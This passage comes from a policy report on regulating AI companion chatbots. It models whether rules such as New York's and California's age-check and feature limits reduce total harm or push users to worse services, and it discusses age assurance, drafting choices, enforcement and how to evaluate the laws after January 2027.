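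Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, so these uploaders look like a better target, but shutting down one of the accounts would have removed at least 70 other models for every uncensored one. That account had converted more than 26,000 models, of which only 364 were uncensored copies. Students, researchers and small companies depend on the same compressed copies to run models on cheap hardware. Requiring a site with over two million models to review every upload by hand would be just as burdensome, and the host might respond by refusing small contributors.

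Checking running apps would do less damage than restricting the underlying models. AI Forensics built a prototype that a host could use for this, which automatically tests whether an image app on Hugging Face will undress people. A comparable test for companions would be harder to design, because novelists could also use a model that writes convincing love scenes.

Hosts could also stop making uncensored models so easy to find. The number of GitHub projects using them began to climb in mid-2025, before the surge in new models, as Ollama's catalogue matured. Ollama appeared in the instructions of 43% of the projects, and 30% used one uncensored model family that it listed by default. The timing suggests that convenience matters more than how many models exist, though it doesn't prove that the catalogue caused the growth. Removing uncensored models from default lists, or putting them behind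 an age check, could stop a curious 14-year-old who would otherwise need only one command to run one, but it would hardly slow an experienced hobbyist.

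## Working out whether a rule raises or lowers total harm

A rule on companion apps can make one service safer, push some of its users to a worse one, and lead others to stop using companion apps. A lawmaker has to add up these effects to find out whether total harm rises or falls.

### The break-even harm ratio

Drug policy researchers have worked on the same problem. A chapter on harm reduction from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, quotes a formula by MacCoun and Reuter (2001) in which total harm equals the harm per use, times the amount each user uses, times the number of users. A policy can therefore reduce use and still raise total harm if the remaining use becomes dangerous enough. *Setting goals for drug policy* also distinguishes reducing use from reducing harm, but accepts that zero use would mean zero harm.

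For displacement it is easier to count hours than users. Suppose an average hour on a companion app did harm *h* before the rule. Afterwards, those former hours divide into three shares:

- *s* stays on the regulated service, where an hour now does harm *c*
- *m* moves to a service outside the rule, where an hour does harm *d*
- *q* stops and does no further harm

The shares add up to 1, and total harm falls if

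s·c + m·d < h

The break-even harm ratio is how many times more harmful an hour at the destination must be, compared with an hour before the rule, for displacement to cancel the rule's benefit. Solving for it gives

d/h = (1 − s·c/h) / m

The same ratio can be written as a sum:

d/h = 1 + q/m + (s/m)·(1 − c/h)

The sum starts at 1 because moving to an equally harmful service leaves total harm unchanged. The second term is the hours of use that stop for each hour that moves to another service. The third is the reduction in harm for people who stay, per hour that moves. If a rule makes the regulated service no safer and nobody stops, the ratio is 1, and moving to any service more harmful than the old app raises total harm.

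Users who circumvent the rule count as staying, but those who do so with a VPN usually get the unprotected version. Their hours still cause harm *h*, which brings the average *c* back up.

Nobody has measured harm per hour on any companion app, so the formula alone can't show whether a rule raises or lowers total harm. But using it means that critics who claim users will end up somewhere worse have to say how much worse, which makes the claim specific enough to argue about. The answer may also differ by type of harm. A companion that runs on a home computer probably carries less risk of leaks than the old app but more danger in a crisis. Lawmakers should work out a separate ratio for each harm they care about.

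### Three worked cases

In the adult-site study by Brown and colleagues, *s* is about 0.6 for the sites that restricted access, mostly through VPNs, and the other two shares are about 0.2 each. If we assume that an hour through a VPN does the same harm as before, the ratio is (1 − 0.6)/0.2 = 2. If the VPN hours did 10% more harm, the ratio would drop to 1.7.

Sampling error affects the break-even ratio more. Brown and colleagues' standard errors imply that total time on adult sites fell by between 0.3 and 0.7 minutes a week per device. Applying that range to the top 25 sites, and holding the drop on restricted sites fixed, gives a break-even ratio of about 1.4 to 3.5. The researchers make no claim about whether the fall in viewing left anyone better off.

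The second case is a hypothetical companion rule under which 60% of former hours stay on a service that now causes 0.7 times its old harm per hour, 25% move elsewhere, and 15% stop. The hours that stay then cause 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 of the old total. For total harm to stay the same, the hours that move would have to cause the other 0.58, a ratio of new to old harm per hour of 0.58/0.25 = 2.32.

That calculation treats every hour of use before the rule as equally harmful. In the third case the rule and the hours are the same, but before the rule the people who move accounted for 50% of the harm, those who stay for 40% and those who stop for 10%. An hour of a mover's use was therefore three times as harmful as an hour of anyone else's. Using shares of earlier harm instead of shares of hours, the stayers' harm falls from 0.4 to 0.28 and the quitters' from 0.1 to zero. Total harm is then unchanged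 if the movers' harm rises from 0.5 to 0.72, so the break-even ratio is 0.72/0.5 = 1.44.

| Case | Stay | Move | Stop | Harm per hour on the regulated service, compared with before | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult sites, by hours | 60% | 20% | 20% | 1 (assumed) | 2.00 |
| Invented rule, by hours | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0.7 (invented) | 2.32 |
| Same rule, by earlier harm | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.7 (invented) | 1.44 |

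The third case is probably the most realistic. If the companion users who leave are like self-excluded gamblers, who already had problems before they moved, counting hours makes a rule look safer than it is.

All three cases also assume that movers spend as much time with AI companions after moving as they did before. If the movers in the third case spent 50% more time because their new app had no limits, the ratio would fall from 1.44 to 0.96. The rule would then raise total harm even if an hour on the new app were no more harmful than an hour on the old one.

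The formula also leaves out people who haven't started yet. The National Academies chapter warns that the formula's three components affect one another, because making an activity less harmful can encourage people to take it up. A safer companion app could attract users who would otherwise have stayed away, while age checks could put off newcomers, as Reddit's quarantines did. After a few years, people who start after the rule takes effect may outnumber those who were already using companions, so a long-range estimate should compare the hours of use expected with and without the rule.

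### What people lose when they stop

So far, this section has counted stopping as pure gain. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that opposes most of the new restrictions, objects to that. Its *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) cites a survey in which 72% of young people had tried an AI companion at least once. Most saw it as a tool rather than a friend, but many used it for advice, to practise social skills or for emotional support. Having tried a companion once doesn't show that a young person benefited from it, and ITIF cites no study of teenagers who had to stop.

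The formula can include this loss. Let *b* be the benefit of a former hour, in the same units as harm, and assume that people who stay or move keep it. The rule then does good on balance if

s·c + m·d + q·b < h

In the second case, if an hour does as much good as harm, the break-even ratio falls from 2.32 to 1.72. If it does 2.2 times as much good as harm, the ratio falls to 1, and the rule does more harm than good unless the users who move end up somewhere safer than the app they left.

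The benefit to count is the one lost by people who quit, which may differ from the average user's. Adults who give up at an age check weren't willing to spend a minute to keep using the companion, so their loss is probably small. A blocked 15-year-old had no choice and may have valued the companion a lot. The loss also depends on what people do instead. A teenager who wanted advice can ask an ordinary assistant, if the law still allows it to answer. Someone who used a companion because no therapist was available has fewer alternatives. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) cites a shortage of mental health professionals that affects more than 122 million Americans.

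Any distress that a change causes among people who stay counts toward *c*. A badly handled change could push *c* above *h* for a while, even on a service that follows the law.

### Separate sums for minors and adults

The New York law is meant to change what minors experience. An adult like Dale who passes the age check keeps the same companion, so *c* equals *h* for him. The law can reduce harm among adults only if some of them stop using companions, and it raises harm if enough of them switch to more harmful ones.

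A single average can mislead. Suppose, as an invented example, that minors account for 100 of every 1,000 hours of weekly use, that an hour did the same harm at any age before the rule, and that the apps and models users switch to are three times as harmful as the old app.

| | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Hours before the rule | 100 | 900 |
| Hours that stay | 50, at half the old harm | 855, at the old harm |
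| Hours that move | 20 | 27 |
| Hours that stop | 30 | 18 |
| Break-even ratio | 3.75 | 1.67 |
| Change in harm, in old hours' worth | −15 | +36 |

Only 3% of adult hours moved, but the harm they add outweighs the benefit to minors. In this example, the rule is still worth having only if the legislature counts harm to a minor as more than 2.4 times as important as the same harm to an adult. According to the National Academies chapter, society typically gives more consideration to children's welfare because they are the most vulnerable and the least able to act in their own interests. But lawmakers should choose the weight openly, before they see the results.

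Small changes in adult behaviour have a large effect on total harm, so the form of the age check matters. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that operators must offer several methods, including at least one that doesn't rely on government identification, and must delete the age data afterwards. These requirements may keep more adults from leaving.

Minors who stay on regulated apps may not get the protections meant for them, because a 15-year-old who passes as an adult gets the adult version, with every feature that the law forbids for children. If this were true of half the hours that minors still spend on regulated apps in the example, their break-even ratio would drop from 3.75 to 3.13.

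### The displacement argument and the replies to it

Opponents have used displacement as a general argument against strict rules, often before anyone had data on companions. In the Washington Examiner's *False GUARD* (2026), Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, opposes a federal bill to ban under-18s from AI companions. Barkley argues that only responsible American companies would obey, making foreign services and unmoderated open models more attractive. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025), by New York University researchers, makes the same point more cautiously and warns that poorly designed laws "could end up driving children to products with the least protection".

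The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, extends the argument to online restrictions in general. It says that age checks on adult sites sent people to lesser-known and more dangerous sites, and quotes a VPN company whose traffic in Texas rose by 275% in a day. It also cites a 2009 French law under which people who repeatedly shared pirated music could lose their internet access. Studies found no substantial deterrent effect, and the agency that ran the scheme cost millions.

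The French law apparently failed to change what people did, so it wasted money, but that doesn't show that anyone ended up worse off. VPN use doesn't show it either, because people stay on the same site. A rule can backfire only if it moves people to a more harmful service. R Street relied on a study of searches for evidence of such a move, but the browsing data contradict it, since they show almost no shift to obscure sites.

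None of these three sources estimates how many companion users would move or how much worse off they would be. Without those numbers, the argument applies equally to a crisis-referral duty that nobody would notice and to a total ban. ITIF, however, supports protocols that refer suicidal users to help, while its *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* opposes bans, partly because minors evade them with VPNs or their parents' details.

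EFF, a digital civil-liberties group, gives more weight to other objections to the federal bill, that companies would have to collect sensitive identity data and that teenagers would lose useful tools. These objections concern people who stay on regulated apps or stop using AI companions, so they would still apply even if nobody moved offshore.

Barkley adds that ChatGPT's score on KORA, a child safety benchmark, rose from 37% for a model released in May 2024 to 71% for one released in March 2026. If large companies are making their models safer anyway, the harm under a rule should be compared with the harm they would have done without it, which may be well below last year's. As their models improve, the safety gap between them and neglected apps also widens, so moving to those apps adds more risk. KORA's scores for ChatGPT don't show whether dedicated companion apps are improving too.

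Supporters of rules reply first that some displacement doesn't mean a rule has failed. The arithmetic supports them. In the second case, a quarter of all hours moved, and harm still fell unless the destinations were 2.32 times as bad. For gambling, Newall and Jonsson cite an academic consensus that preventing harm means reducing the total amount people gamble, which would make modest displacement tolerable if overall use fell. That principle applies to companions only if harm rises and falls with hours, which nobody has established.

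A second reply is that barriers stop casual users. The adult-site laws did end some use, and the Chinese closures probably did too. But casual users are harmed least, so counting the users who leave can overstate how much harm a rule prevents. The reply is more persuasive about future harm, because some of today's casual users would have become heavy ones.

Evidence from Australia is discouraging for the third reply, that norms will change. In December 2025 Australia became the first country to ban under-16s from the major social media platforms. In *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) surveyed teenagers four months later and found that about 25% of those aged 14 and 15 were complying with the ban. Two months later, the figure was about 5%. In an earlier version of the study, *Why Bans Fail*, most of the 746 teenagers believed their banned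 peers were still on the platforms.

The teenagers said they would comply only if two in three of their peers did, and they saw those who complied as less popular. Cass Sunstein, one of the researchers, puts the tipping point slightly higher, at around three-quarters, in Weekly SA Mirror's *Lessons from Australia’s social media ban for kids*. He cites the fall in American smoking as proof that such norms can shift. But other people can see and disapprove of smoking, whereas many people talk to an AI companion alone in their bedroom.

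That privacy could also help a companion rule work. Giving up a companion doesn't cut a teenager off from friends who keep using theirs, as leaving Instagram can. Compliance may therefore not depend on a tipping point, so the Australian result doesn't imply that 95% of teenagers would ignore a ban on companions. The result also doesn't show that the ban backfired, because most of the teenagers kept using the platforms the law had banned them from rather than moving somewhere worse.

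### Checking the estimate after 1 January 2027

The New York, Oregon and Washington laws start on the same day, which gives researchers a chance to replace invented shares with measured ones. To do this, they need to compare those states with states where nothing changed. Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026) lists 11 states that had passed chatbot laws by June, and ITIF's account of crisis-referral laws adds New Hampshire, which leaves at most 38 states for comparison. California is a particularly poor comparison because it has its own companion laws and, Levy reports, its governor signed limits on addictive social media features in September.

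The pool of comparison states may shrink further when legislatures reconvene in January. Researchers can use Gluck and Fryc's (2026) weekly tracker of chatbot bills to drop a state from the pool on the day its own law takes effect.

With only three new laws to study, chance differences between states are a serious problem. Researchers can use a placebo test to address this, pretending that each comparison state had adopted the law and calculating the law's "effect" there. If the change in New York is larger than in all 38 comparison states, luck alone would produce that result about once in 39 times.

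Differences between the three laws can also help show why adults leave. New York makes a dozen features depend on an age check. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* describes Oregon's limits on simulated romance with minors and Washington's hourly reminders for minors. If adults leave because of age checks, companion apps should lose more adult users in New York than in Oregon or Washington.

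Researchers should measure a law's effects from the day each app changes, which can differ from the day the law takes effect. Because of a court case, Pornhub didn't block visitors in Texas until almost six months after the age-check law took effect, while in most states it acted a few days early. Researchers should open test accounts in every state and record when each app introduces a check or removes a feature. Some companies may apply New York's rules across the country. Apps would then change in the comparison states too, and the study would find no effect even though the law had affected users everywhere.

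A New York law requiring mental health warnings on social media is due to start on the same day, although *NetChoice Challenges New York’s Social Media Warning Law Before 2027 Start* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a trade group has asked a court to block it. The same group is fighting the state's limits on addictive feeds, according to *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026). Either measure could cause a jump in VPN use in January. Oregon and Washington provide a check, since New York's social media laws don't apply there.

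Researchers can buy browsing data later, because panels record it continuously. A 16-week baseline, as in the adult-site study, would begin on 11 September 2026. Researchers can't collect survey answers retroactively, so they have to run the first survey before 1 January. They should ask about hours spent on every companion service, including second apps and self-hosted models, and about signs of dependence, loneliness and overspending. They should then survey the same people again, with enough 15- to 17-year-olds to report their results separately.

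A random sample of teenagers would include too few companion users to measure how many move to offshore apps or self-hosted models. If companions were as common among New York teenagers as among Australian children, a survey of 2,000 would find about 160 users. If 10% of those moved, the estimate would rest on 16 people, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. Researchers should recruit existing companion users instead.

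Each source can also give false signals:

| Source | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing panels with fixed home locations | Hours on each service, even through a VPN | Can't separate adults who passed a check from people who evaded it; may leave out minors |
| Google searches | The direction of change, within days | New Yorkers on VPNs disappear from New York's figures and may inflate a comparison state's |
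| VPN companies' figures | The timing of a surge | A large percentage rise can start from a small base and have another cause |
| App companies' user counts | Departures and failed age checks | A VPN user in Buffalo looks like a departure from New York and a new user elsewhere |
| Crisis-referral reports | How often services detect distress | Referrals fall if users leave, if detection gets worse or if fewer people are in distress |
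| Repeated surveys | Every destination, self-hosting included | People misjudge their hours, and those who left may stop answering |

Crisis-referral reports will also arrive late. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* says that California's annual reports begin on 1 July 2027 and that New York's earlier companion law requires none. Washington's new law requires annual public reporting, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*. Offshore services are unlikely to file reports. Deaths matter most, but they are too rare for a comparison of three states to detect a difference within a year or two.

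To estimate *c* and *d*, auditors could run the same scripted conversations on regulated apps and on the apps that people move to. The scripts would test how each app responds when a user says they are 14, mentions suicide or tries to say goodbye. The results would measure safeguards, not harm, so researchers would still have to judge how much harm a missing safeguard adds, and should publish a range of estimates.

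Legislators should decide in advance which result would make them reconsider. Under the invented rule, 15% of hours stop and the regulated service does 0.7 times as much harm per hour as before. If auditors judge the destinations to be twice as harmful as the old app, total harm rises once more than 31% of hours move. If they are three times as harmful, the limit is 18%. If the survey shows that the users who moved were already the most harmed, the calculation should use shares of harm instead of shares of hours, which lowers both limits.

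One reading isn't enough, because adherence in Australia collapsed between the fourth month and the sixth. Lawmakers should revise the law if the share of hours that moved is above the limit at both two and six months, or if it breaches the limit among minors alone. Opponents should accept the same test. If only 5% of hours moved at both readings, the destinations would have to be almost nine times as harmful as the old app for the rule to raise total harm, and anyone who had predicted that harmful move offshore would need evidence of a gap that large.

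## Writing a rule that fewer users leave

How many users stay, move elsewhere or quit depends partly on how lawmakers write the rule. They have to decide which chatbots it covers, what it forbids, what adults must prove and how they must prove it, when it takes effect, and what happens to companies that ignore it. China, New York and California have answered most of these questions differently.

### Which chatbots to cover

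The narrowest rule covers only products sold as companions. Under it, people can use an ordinary assistant without an age check, and companion users who dislike the rule can lawfully switch to one. Most of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed about moving a companion had chosen another large assistant, which is usually safer than a small offshore app. But teenagers can switch too and lose the protection meant for them, and a company can avoid the rule by calling its companion a storytelling app.

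California's law covers any chatbot that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship, so a company can't avoid it by relabelling its product. But the definition leaves some companies unsure whether the law applies to them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that this may depend on subjective judgements, such as whether a customer's repeated exchanges with a chatbot count as "sustained".

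New York's law is the broadest, and its exemptions are narrow. The bill text from the New York State Senate exempts a research or technical assistant only if it cannot respond on other topics. A homework tutor that will also chat about football falls under the law, which then forbids it to imply a professional relationship with a pupil or act as an authority figure. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, an employers' group's objection to an earlier version, argues that the bill would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools. That overstates the effect, because minors can still use a chatbot without the listed features, but the restrictions do make chatbots worse tutors.

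A broad scope also encourages companies to remove persona features from their assistants, as Doubao and Qwen did in China despite exemptions for tutoring and work tools. An exemption keeps a service available only if the company can tell beforehand that it qualifies. 董 and 汪 (2026), two legal scholars at Xiamen University, propose a general definition with a list of examples. Lawmakers could add such a list to Oregon's behavioural test and apply the duties to an assistant's persona feature instead of the whole assistant. Most adults would then never face an age check, and those with a companion could keep it on a large service.

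### What to forbid

Fraser and colleagues sort companion rules into three kinds: "locks and blocks" that restrict access or content, measures against unhealthy relationships, and duties that make companies account for what they do. They argue that a good law needs all three. The three main texts combine them in very different proportions.

| | China | New York | California SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|
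| Main duty | Do not induce emotional dependence | Do not provide twelve listed features | Assess risks and take reasonable measures against 14 listed behaviours |
| Who receives the protection | Everyone, with a ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors | Anyone the operator has not established to be an adult | Children, or everyone if the operator does not determine ages |
| How strict it is | Companies must largely judge for themselves | One output "at any point" in a conversation can break the law | Companies must act reasonably |
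| Highest penalty | RMB 200,000 | $25,000 per violation | $15,000 per affected child, for intentional violations |

The Chinese duty is the hardest to apply. It has two parts, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the law firm's full Japanese translation of the Measures. Article 8 forbids companies from pandering to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Article 10 forbids companies from making dependence a goal of the service. The Measures also require pop-up warnings for users who show signs of dependence, which implies that some dependence will occur on lawful services. But a company can't easily prove that it didn't encourage a user's dependence, and it may discover that a design went too far only after thousands of people are attached.

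Experts disagree about whether duties this open are a good idea. Fraser and colleagues want a general duty of care because narrow rules target specific harms and leave companies' power over users intact. ITIF objects that companies facing a vague duty may overcorrect and make companions harder for everyone to use. The Chinese closures support ITIF's prediction. An open-ended duty does the least damage where overreacting has minor consequences, as with crisis referrals, and the most where the easiest way to comply is to delete the companion.

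New York's list gives engineers more guidance. One item bars the chatbot from using personal matters that the user mentioned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. Other items, such as those on flattery and "personal opinions", are much less precise. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that it's unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. The list's first item alone comes close to banning roleplay, because it covers any fictional character that is human, alive or has human emotions. A 16-year-old couldn't talk to a fictional detective or dragon. Because each violation carries a penalty, companies have good reason to make the version for unverified users even blander than the law requires, which gives users more reason to leave.

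California's list overlaps with New York's. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the enacted text, lists simulated romance, claims to be human or conscious, excessive praise and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. But California requires only "reasonable measures" to prevent these, so one bad reply doesn't necessarily break the law, and a company can risk running a version that teenagers still enjoy. The company must also limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. Each operator applies the daily limit separately, so a teenager who reaches it can open a rival's app and start again. If that app also complies, the teenager still has the other protections.

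A ban on the relationship itself is easier to understand than either list. China bans virtual partners and relatives for minors, and California came close to a wider ban in 2025. California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have kept children from any companion "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or sexual exchanges, among other things, but the governor vetoed it. Almost any language model can do these things in some conversation, so few companies could safely have admitted children. Such a ban gives teenagers who are already attached to a companion no reason to stay on regulated apps, though it may also keep many others from starting.

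The best way to keep users in safer services is probably a short, specific list of what chatbots may not do with minors, plus safeguards for all ages that users rarely notice. The list should include romance and sexual content, but it could drop opinions and fictional characters with little loss of safety.

### What adults keep

Eichen and Leong explain that under many state laws, a company's duties towards minors begin only when it knows or should know that a user is a minor. Adults don't have to prove their age, so few of them leave. But this approach rewards companies for not finding out how old their users are.

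New York reverses the burden by allowing an operator to provide the listed features only if the user isn't a known minor and the operator has checked that with an approved method. The Business Council complains that this contradicts the law's definition of a covered minor, which depends on the operator's actual knowledge. The drafting is awkward, but both conditions must be met, so a company that knows nothing about Dale's age has to withhold the features.

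California lets companies avoid checking ages if they apply children's protections to everyone. An adult on such a service gets no simulated romance, and the time and memory limits stay in place until the operator actually knows the user isn't a child. A company that runs a homework helper loses little by choosing this option, but one that runs a romance app would no longer be able to offer its product.

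The same law gives companion companies a strong incentive to exclude minors. An operator that excludes them must only check users' ages and publicly describe how the check works. It is exempt from the risk assessments, parental controls and audits. Small companies may well choose to exclude minors for this reason. California's detailed protections would then apply mainly to general assistants, and a teenager who wanted a dedicated companion would have to lie about their age or find a noncompliant service. If lawmakers want teenagers in safer services, they have to make it worthwhile for companies to offer a teenage version, for instance by publishing a model risk assessment that small companies can adapt.

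Adults in China can still use virtual partners, but they have less anonymity to protect. According to Latham & Watkins, an earlier regulation also requires providers to verify users' real identities. An American law that copied this requirement would probably drive far more adults away from regulated apps than New York's law would.

### How to check ages

*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways to establish age: verifying it from evidence such as a document, estimating it from a face, inferring it from behaviour, and relying on parents. A service can run the check itself, receive the result from the user's device, or accept a credential the user already holds. The methods differ in how many minors they let through, how much they reveal about users, and how many adults they put off.

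An identity document is good evidence of age if it belongs to the person showing it, but it also links the user's legal name to what may be their most private conversations. Liu and Scheffler (2026), in *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations*, found that 16 of the 25 state laws on adult sites name government ID as an accepted method. Eighteen of the 25 forbid companies to keep personal data after the check, and another five forbid them to retain it at any time. These bans help only if the company obeys them, so it is safer if the company never receives the document.

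Estimating age from a face requires no document, but the error rate depends on the estimated age the company requires users to reach. Suppose a system's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, so about two-thirds of its estimates fall within three years of the person's true age.

| Estimated age needed to pass | 16-year-olds who pass | 17-year-olds who pass | 22-year-olds who fail | 30-year-olds who fail |
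|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 25% | 37% | 9% | Under 0.1% |
| 21 | 5% | 9% | 37% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 84% | 5% |

With a pass mark of 18, over a third of 17-year-olds get the adult version. Raising it to 25 stops almost all of them, but most 22-year-olds then fail and have to show a document or leave. That is a serious problem for companion apps if young adults are their typical users. Real systems may also make larger errors for some groups than for others, so a statute that sets a maximum error rate should require companies to report results by group, and separately for minors and young adults.

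California's main method requires the least from adults. Operating systems will collect a user's age when someone sets up the device, and an app must request the resulting age bracket when the user downloads and opens it. Dale would see no check. But the signal is only as reliable as the age someone entered, so a 15-year-old with a parent's old phone could be classed as an adult. People who reach a chatbot through a web browser may face a stricter test. California's draft rules for browsers would not accept a self-declared age but would allow face estimation, government ID or cryptographic methods.

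A cryptographic credential lets an issuer that already knows a person's age vouch for it, so the chatbot company learns only that the user is over 18. That largely solves the privacy problem between user and company, but the person may still have to show the issuer a document. Even a private check can deter people, as Louisiana's apparently did with Pornhub's visitors.

Inferring age from behaviour interrupts only users the system suspects are minors. Fraser and colleagues describe a version that OpenAI has been developing for ChatGPT. This method puts off few adults, but it requires the company to analyse users' conversations, which are unusually intimate on a companion app.

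New York's requirement that companies offer a method without government ID is looser than news reports suggest. The text requires at least one method that works without government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. A company could therefore offer only two document checks, as long as an outside firm ran one of them anonymously. Adults who refuse to show any document would then lose their companion. Replacing "or" with "and" would fix this, but it would also rule out some simple methods that need no ID.

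Nobody yet knows how many companion users would refuse each method. The adult-site figures show how traffic changed, but not which check people declined. Lawmakers can find out with little effort by requiring operators to report, for each method, how many people start a check, how many abandon it, how many fail it and how many appeal.

### Notice, phasing and safe harbours

New York's governor signed the law 65 days before it takes effect. Operators that run out of time to build an age check may switch off the listed features for everyone in the state. China gave companies longer but set no minimum notice period for their users. A rule should set one and require companies to let users export their character and chat history in a format another app can read. Exports also make it easier to move to an unsafe app, but without them, even people who move to another lawful service have to start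 again.

The order of the duties also matters. If age checks begin months before the feature limits, adults can verify themselves while they still have the companion they want to keep. California roughly follows this order. Its duty to determine ages starts six months before most protections, and audits follow in 2029.

But California's phasing appears to contain a mistake. SB 1119 deletes the earlier law's duties towards known minors with no delayed date, while the sections that replace them start in July 2027. On a plain reading, neither law requires companies to give children AI reminders or break reminders, or to limit sexual content for them, in the first six months of that year. The crisis protocol for all users continues. A transitional clause keeping the old duties in force until July would have avoided the gap.

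Neither New York's law nor SB 1119 has a safe harbour, a provision that protects a company from penalties if it meets stated conditions. One would be especially useful alongside New York's vaguer items. A company could qualify by adopting the age check early, passing an outside test with scripted conversations and publishing the results. It would lose protection if it ignored a known danger. A company that knew how to avoid penalties would have less reason to remove everything that might be risky. The test would need regular updates, or companies would learn to pass it without making their products safer.

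In China, where no other law sets a penalty, regulators first warn a company and order it to correct the problem. They can fine it if it refuses or the case is serious. City-Yuwa's text also encourages companies to test their services in a state-backed sandbox. Doubao's companions closed despite both provisions, which suggests that a company with a valuable main product cares more about certainty in advance than about lenient treatment after a violation.

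### Applying the rule to every company

In Britain, adult sites without age checks gained visitors from those that had them. A companion law will have the same effect if officials enforce it only against the best-known companies. Those companies are the obvious targets. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under consumer protection laws.

New York's law gives officials some ways to go further. The attorney general must run a website for complaints, which compliant companies could use to report rivals. Courts can also hold affiliated companies jointly liable if the companies structured themselves to avoid the law. The law could also tell officials to do what Ofcom does and look first at services that gain users after the start date.

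It is harder to write fair rules for small companies. Before SB 1119 passed, the American Innovators Network argued that it would impose disproportionate costs on startups, according to California State Assembly's *SB 1119*. The law exempts companies with revenue under $500 million from audits until 2032. That probably exempts most dedicated companion apps, including some with the weakest safeguards, although their other duties remain. For companion apps, the number of users is a better threshold than revenue, because one person can run an app with 100,000 users and earn very little. China uses user numbers as one trigger for its safety assessments. The age check and crisis referral should apply to companies of any size, because exempting small ones would create the unsafe alternative that lawmakers fear.

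### How much displacement to accept

A rule that drives no users away may change nothing. Supporters of New York's law would rather lose some users than weaken it. In a New York State Senate press release, James Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media says no one under 18 should use unsafe companions, and he backs age checks that protect privacy. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) presents the bill as a limit on features rather than on chatbots.

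CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, warned that the bill could push minors to foreign-operated companions, and wanted the age limit set at 13. A lower limit would give fewer teenagers a reason to leave, but it would also remove protection from teenagers the same age as Sewell Setzer (14) and Adam Raine (16), whose cases prompted these laws. The best argument for accepting some displacement among minors is that firm limits also protect children who have not yet started using a companion.

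The argument doesn't justify putting adults through a burdensome check if an easier one would protect minors nearly as well. American courts apply a similar test. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided 6–3 in June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornography under intermediate scrutiny, a mid-level standard for laws that burden speech. Liu and Scheffler explain that such a law must serve the government's interest better than having no law would, and must not burden "substantially more speech than is necessary". Evidence of displacement bears on the first requirement, because a law that sends minors somewhere worse serves the interest badly. The availability of device signals and anonymous credentials bears on the second.

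The ruling may not fully protect companion laws. It concerned access to sexual material, while New York's law also restricts opinions, flattery and fictional characters, and makes adults prove their age to receive them. A court could decide that this regulates the content of lawful speech and apply a stricter test. Mandatory reminders on companion apps could face a separate challenge. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) describes a trade group's claim that the state's social media warnings force websites to speak for the government. That suit doesn't involve the chatbot law, but an opponent could make the same argument. A law would be easier to defend, and easier for users to live with, if it covered a narrow list of features and offered a choice of anonymous age checks.

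### Two drafts for one state

Suppose a legislature is choosing between two drafts. The strict one covers nearly all conversational AI, requires services to withhold a New York-style list of features from anyone who hasn't passed a face or document check, and takes effect in 65 days. The lighter one covers chatbots that behave like companions, bans romance and sexual content for minors, relies mainly on the device signal, and takes effect in six months. As in the earlier example, minors account for 100 of every 1,000 weekly hours, and the services people move to are three times as harmful as the old app. All the figures are invented.

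| | Strict draft | Lighter draft |
|---|---|---|
| Minors' hours that stay, move and stop | 40, 20, 40 | 75, 10, 15 |
| Harm in each minor's hour that stays, compared with before | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Adults' hours that stay, move and stop | 825, 45, 30 | 882, 9, 9 |
| Change in harm to minors, in old hours' worth | −28 | −25 |
| Change in harm to adults, in old hours' worth | +60 | +9 |

The strict draft protects minors slightly better but causes much more harm among adults. It would be the better choice only if the legislature counted harm to a minor as more than 17 times as important as the same harm to an adult.

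If the destinations are only 1.5 times as harmful as the old app, the strict draft is better for both minors and adults. If both groups count equally, the two drafts tie when the destinations are almost twice as harmful. Rule writers should therefore estimate how harmful the destinations are before choosing a draft. The benefits of companions matter too, because the strict draft ends 70 hours of use and the lighter one only 24. Even if the destinations are 1.5 times as harmful, the strict draft is no longer better if an hour of companion use does about half as much good as harm.

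The legislature could also combine the two drafts, keeping the strict list for minors and taking the scope, device signal and start date from the lighter draft. If minors then behaved as under the strict draft and adults as under the lighter one, total harm would fall by 19 at the original threefold figure, compared with 16 for the lighter draft. But the device signal lets more teenagers pass as adults. If minors spent five of their 40 remaining hours on the adult version, the combined draft would do worse than the lighter one.

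## Running a regulated companion service that adults keep using

Even under well-written rules, adults will stay with a lawful companion app only if it still offers what they came for. Responsible provision means offering a wanted but risky service lawfully, with safeguards, so that users don't seek it from unsafe suppliers. A company that tries this must decide what adults may do, when to interrupt them and how to withdraw features people have grown attached to.

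### Romance and sex for verified adults

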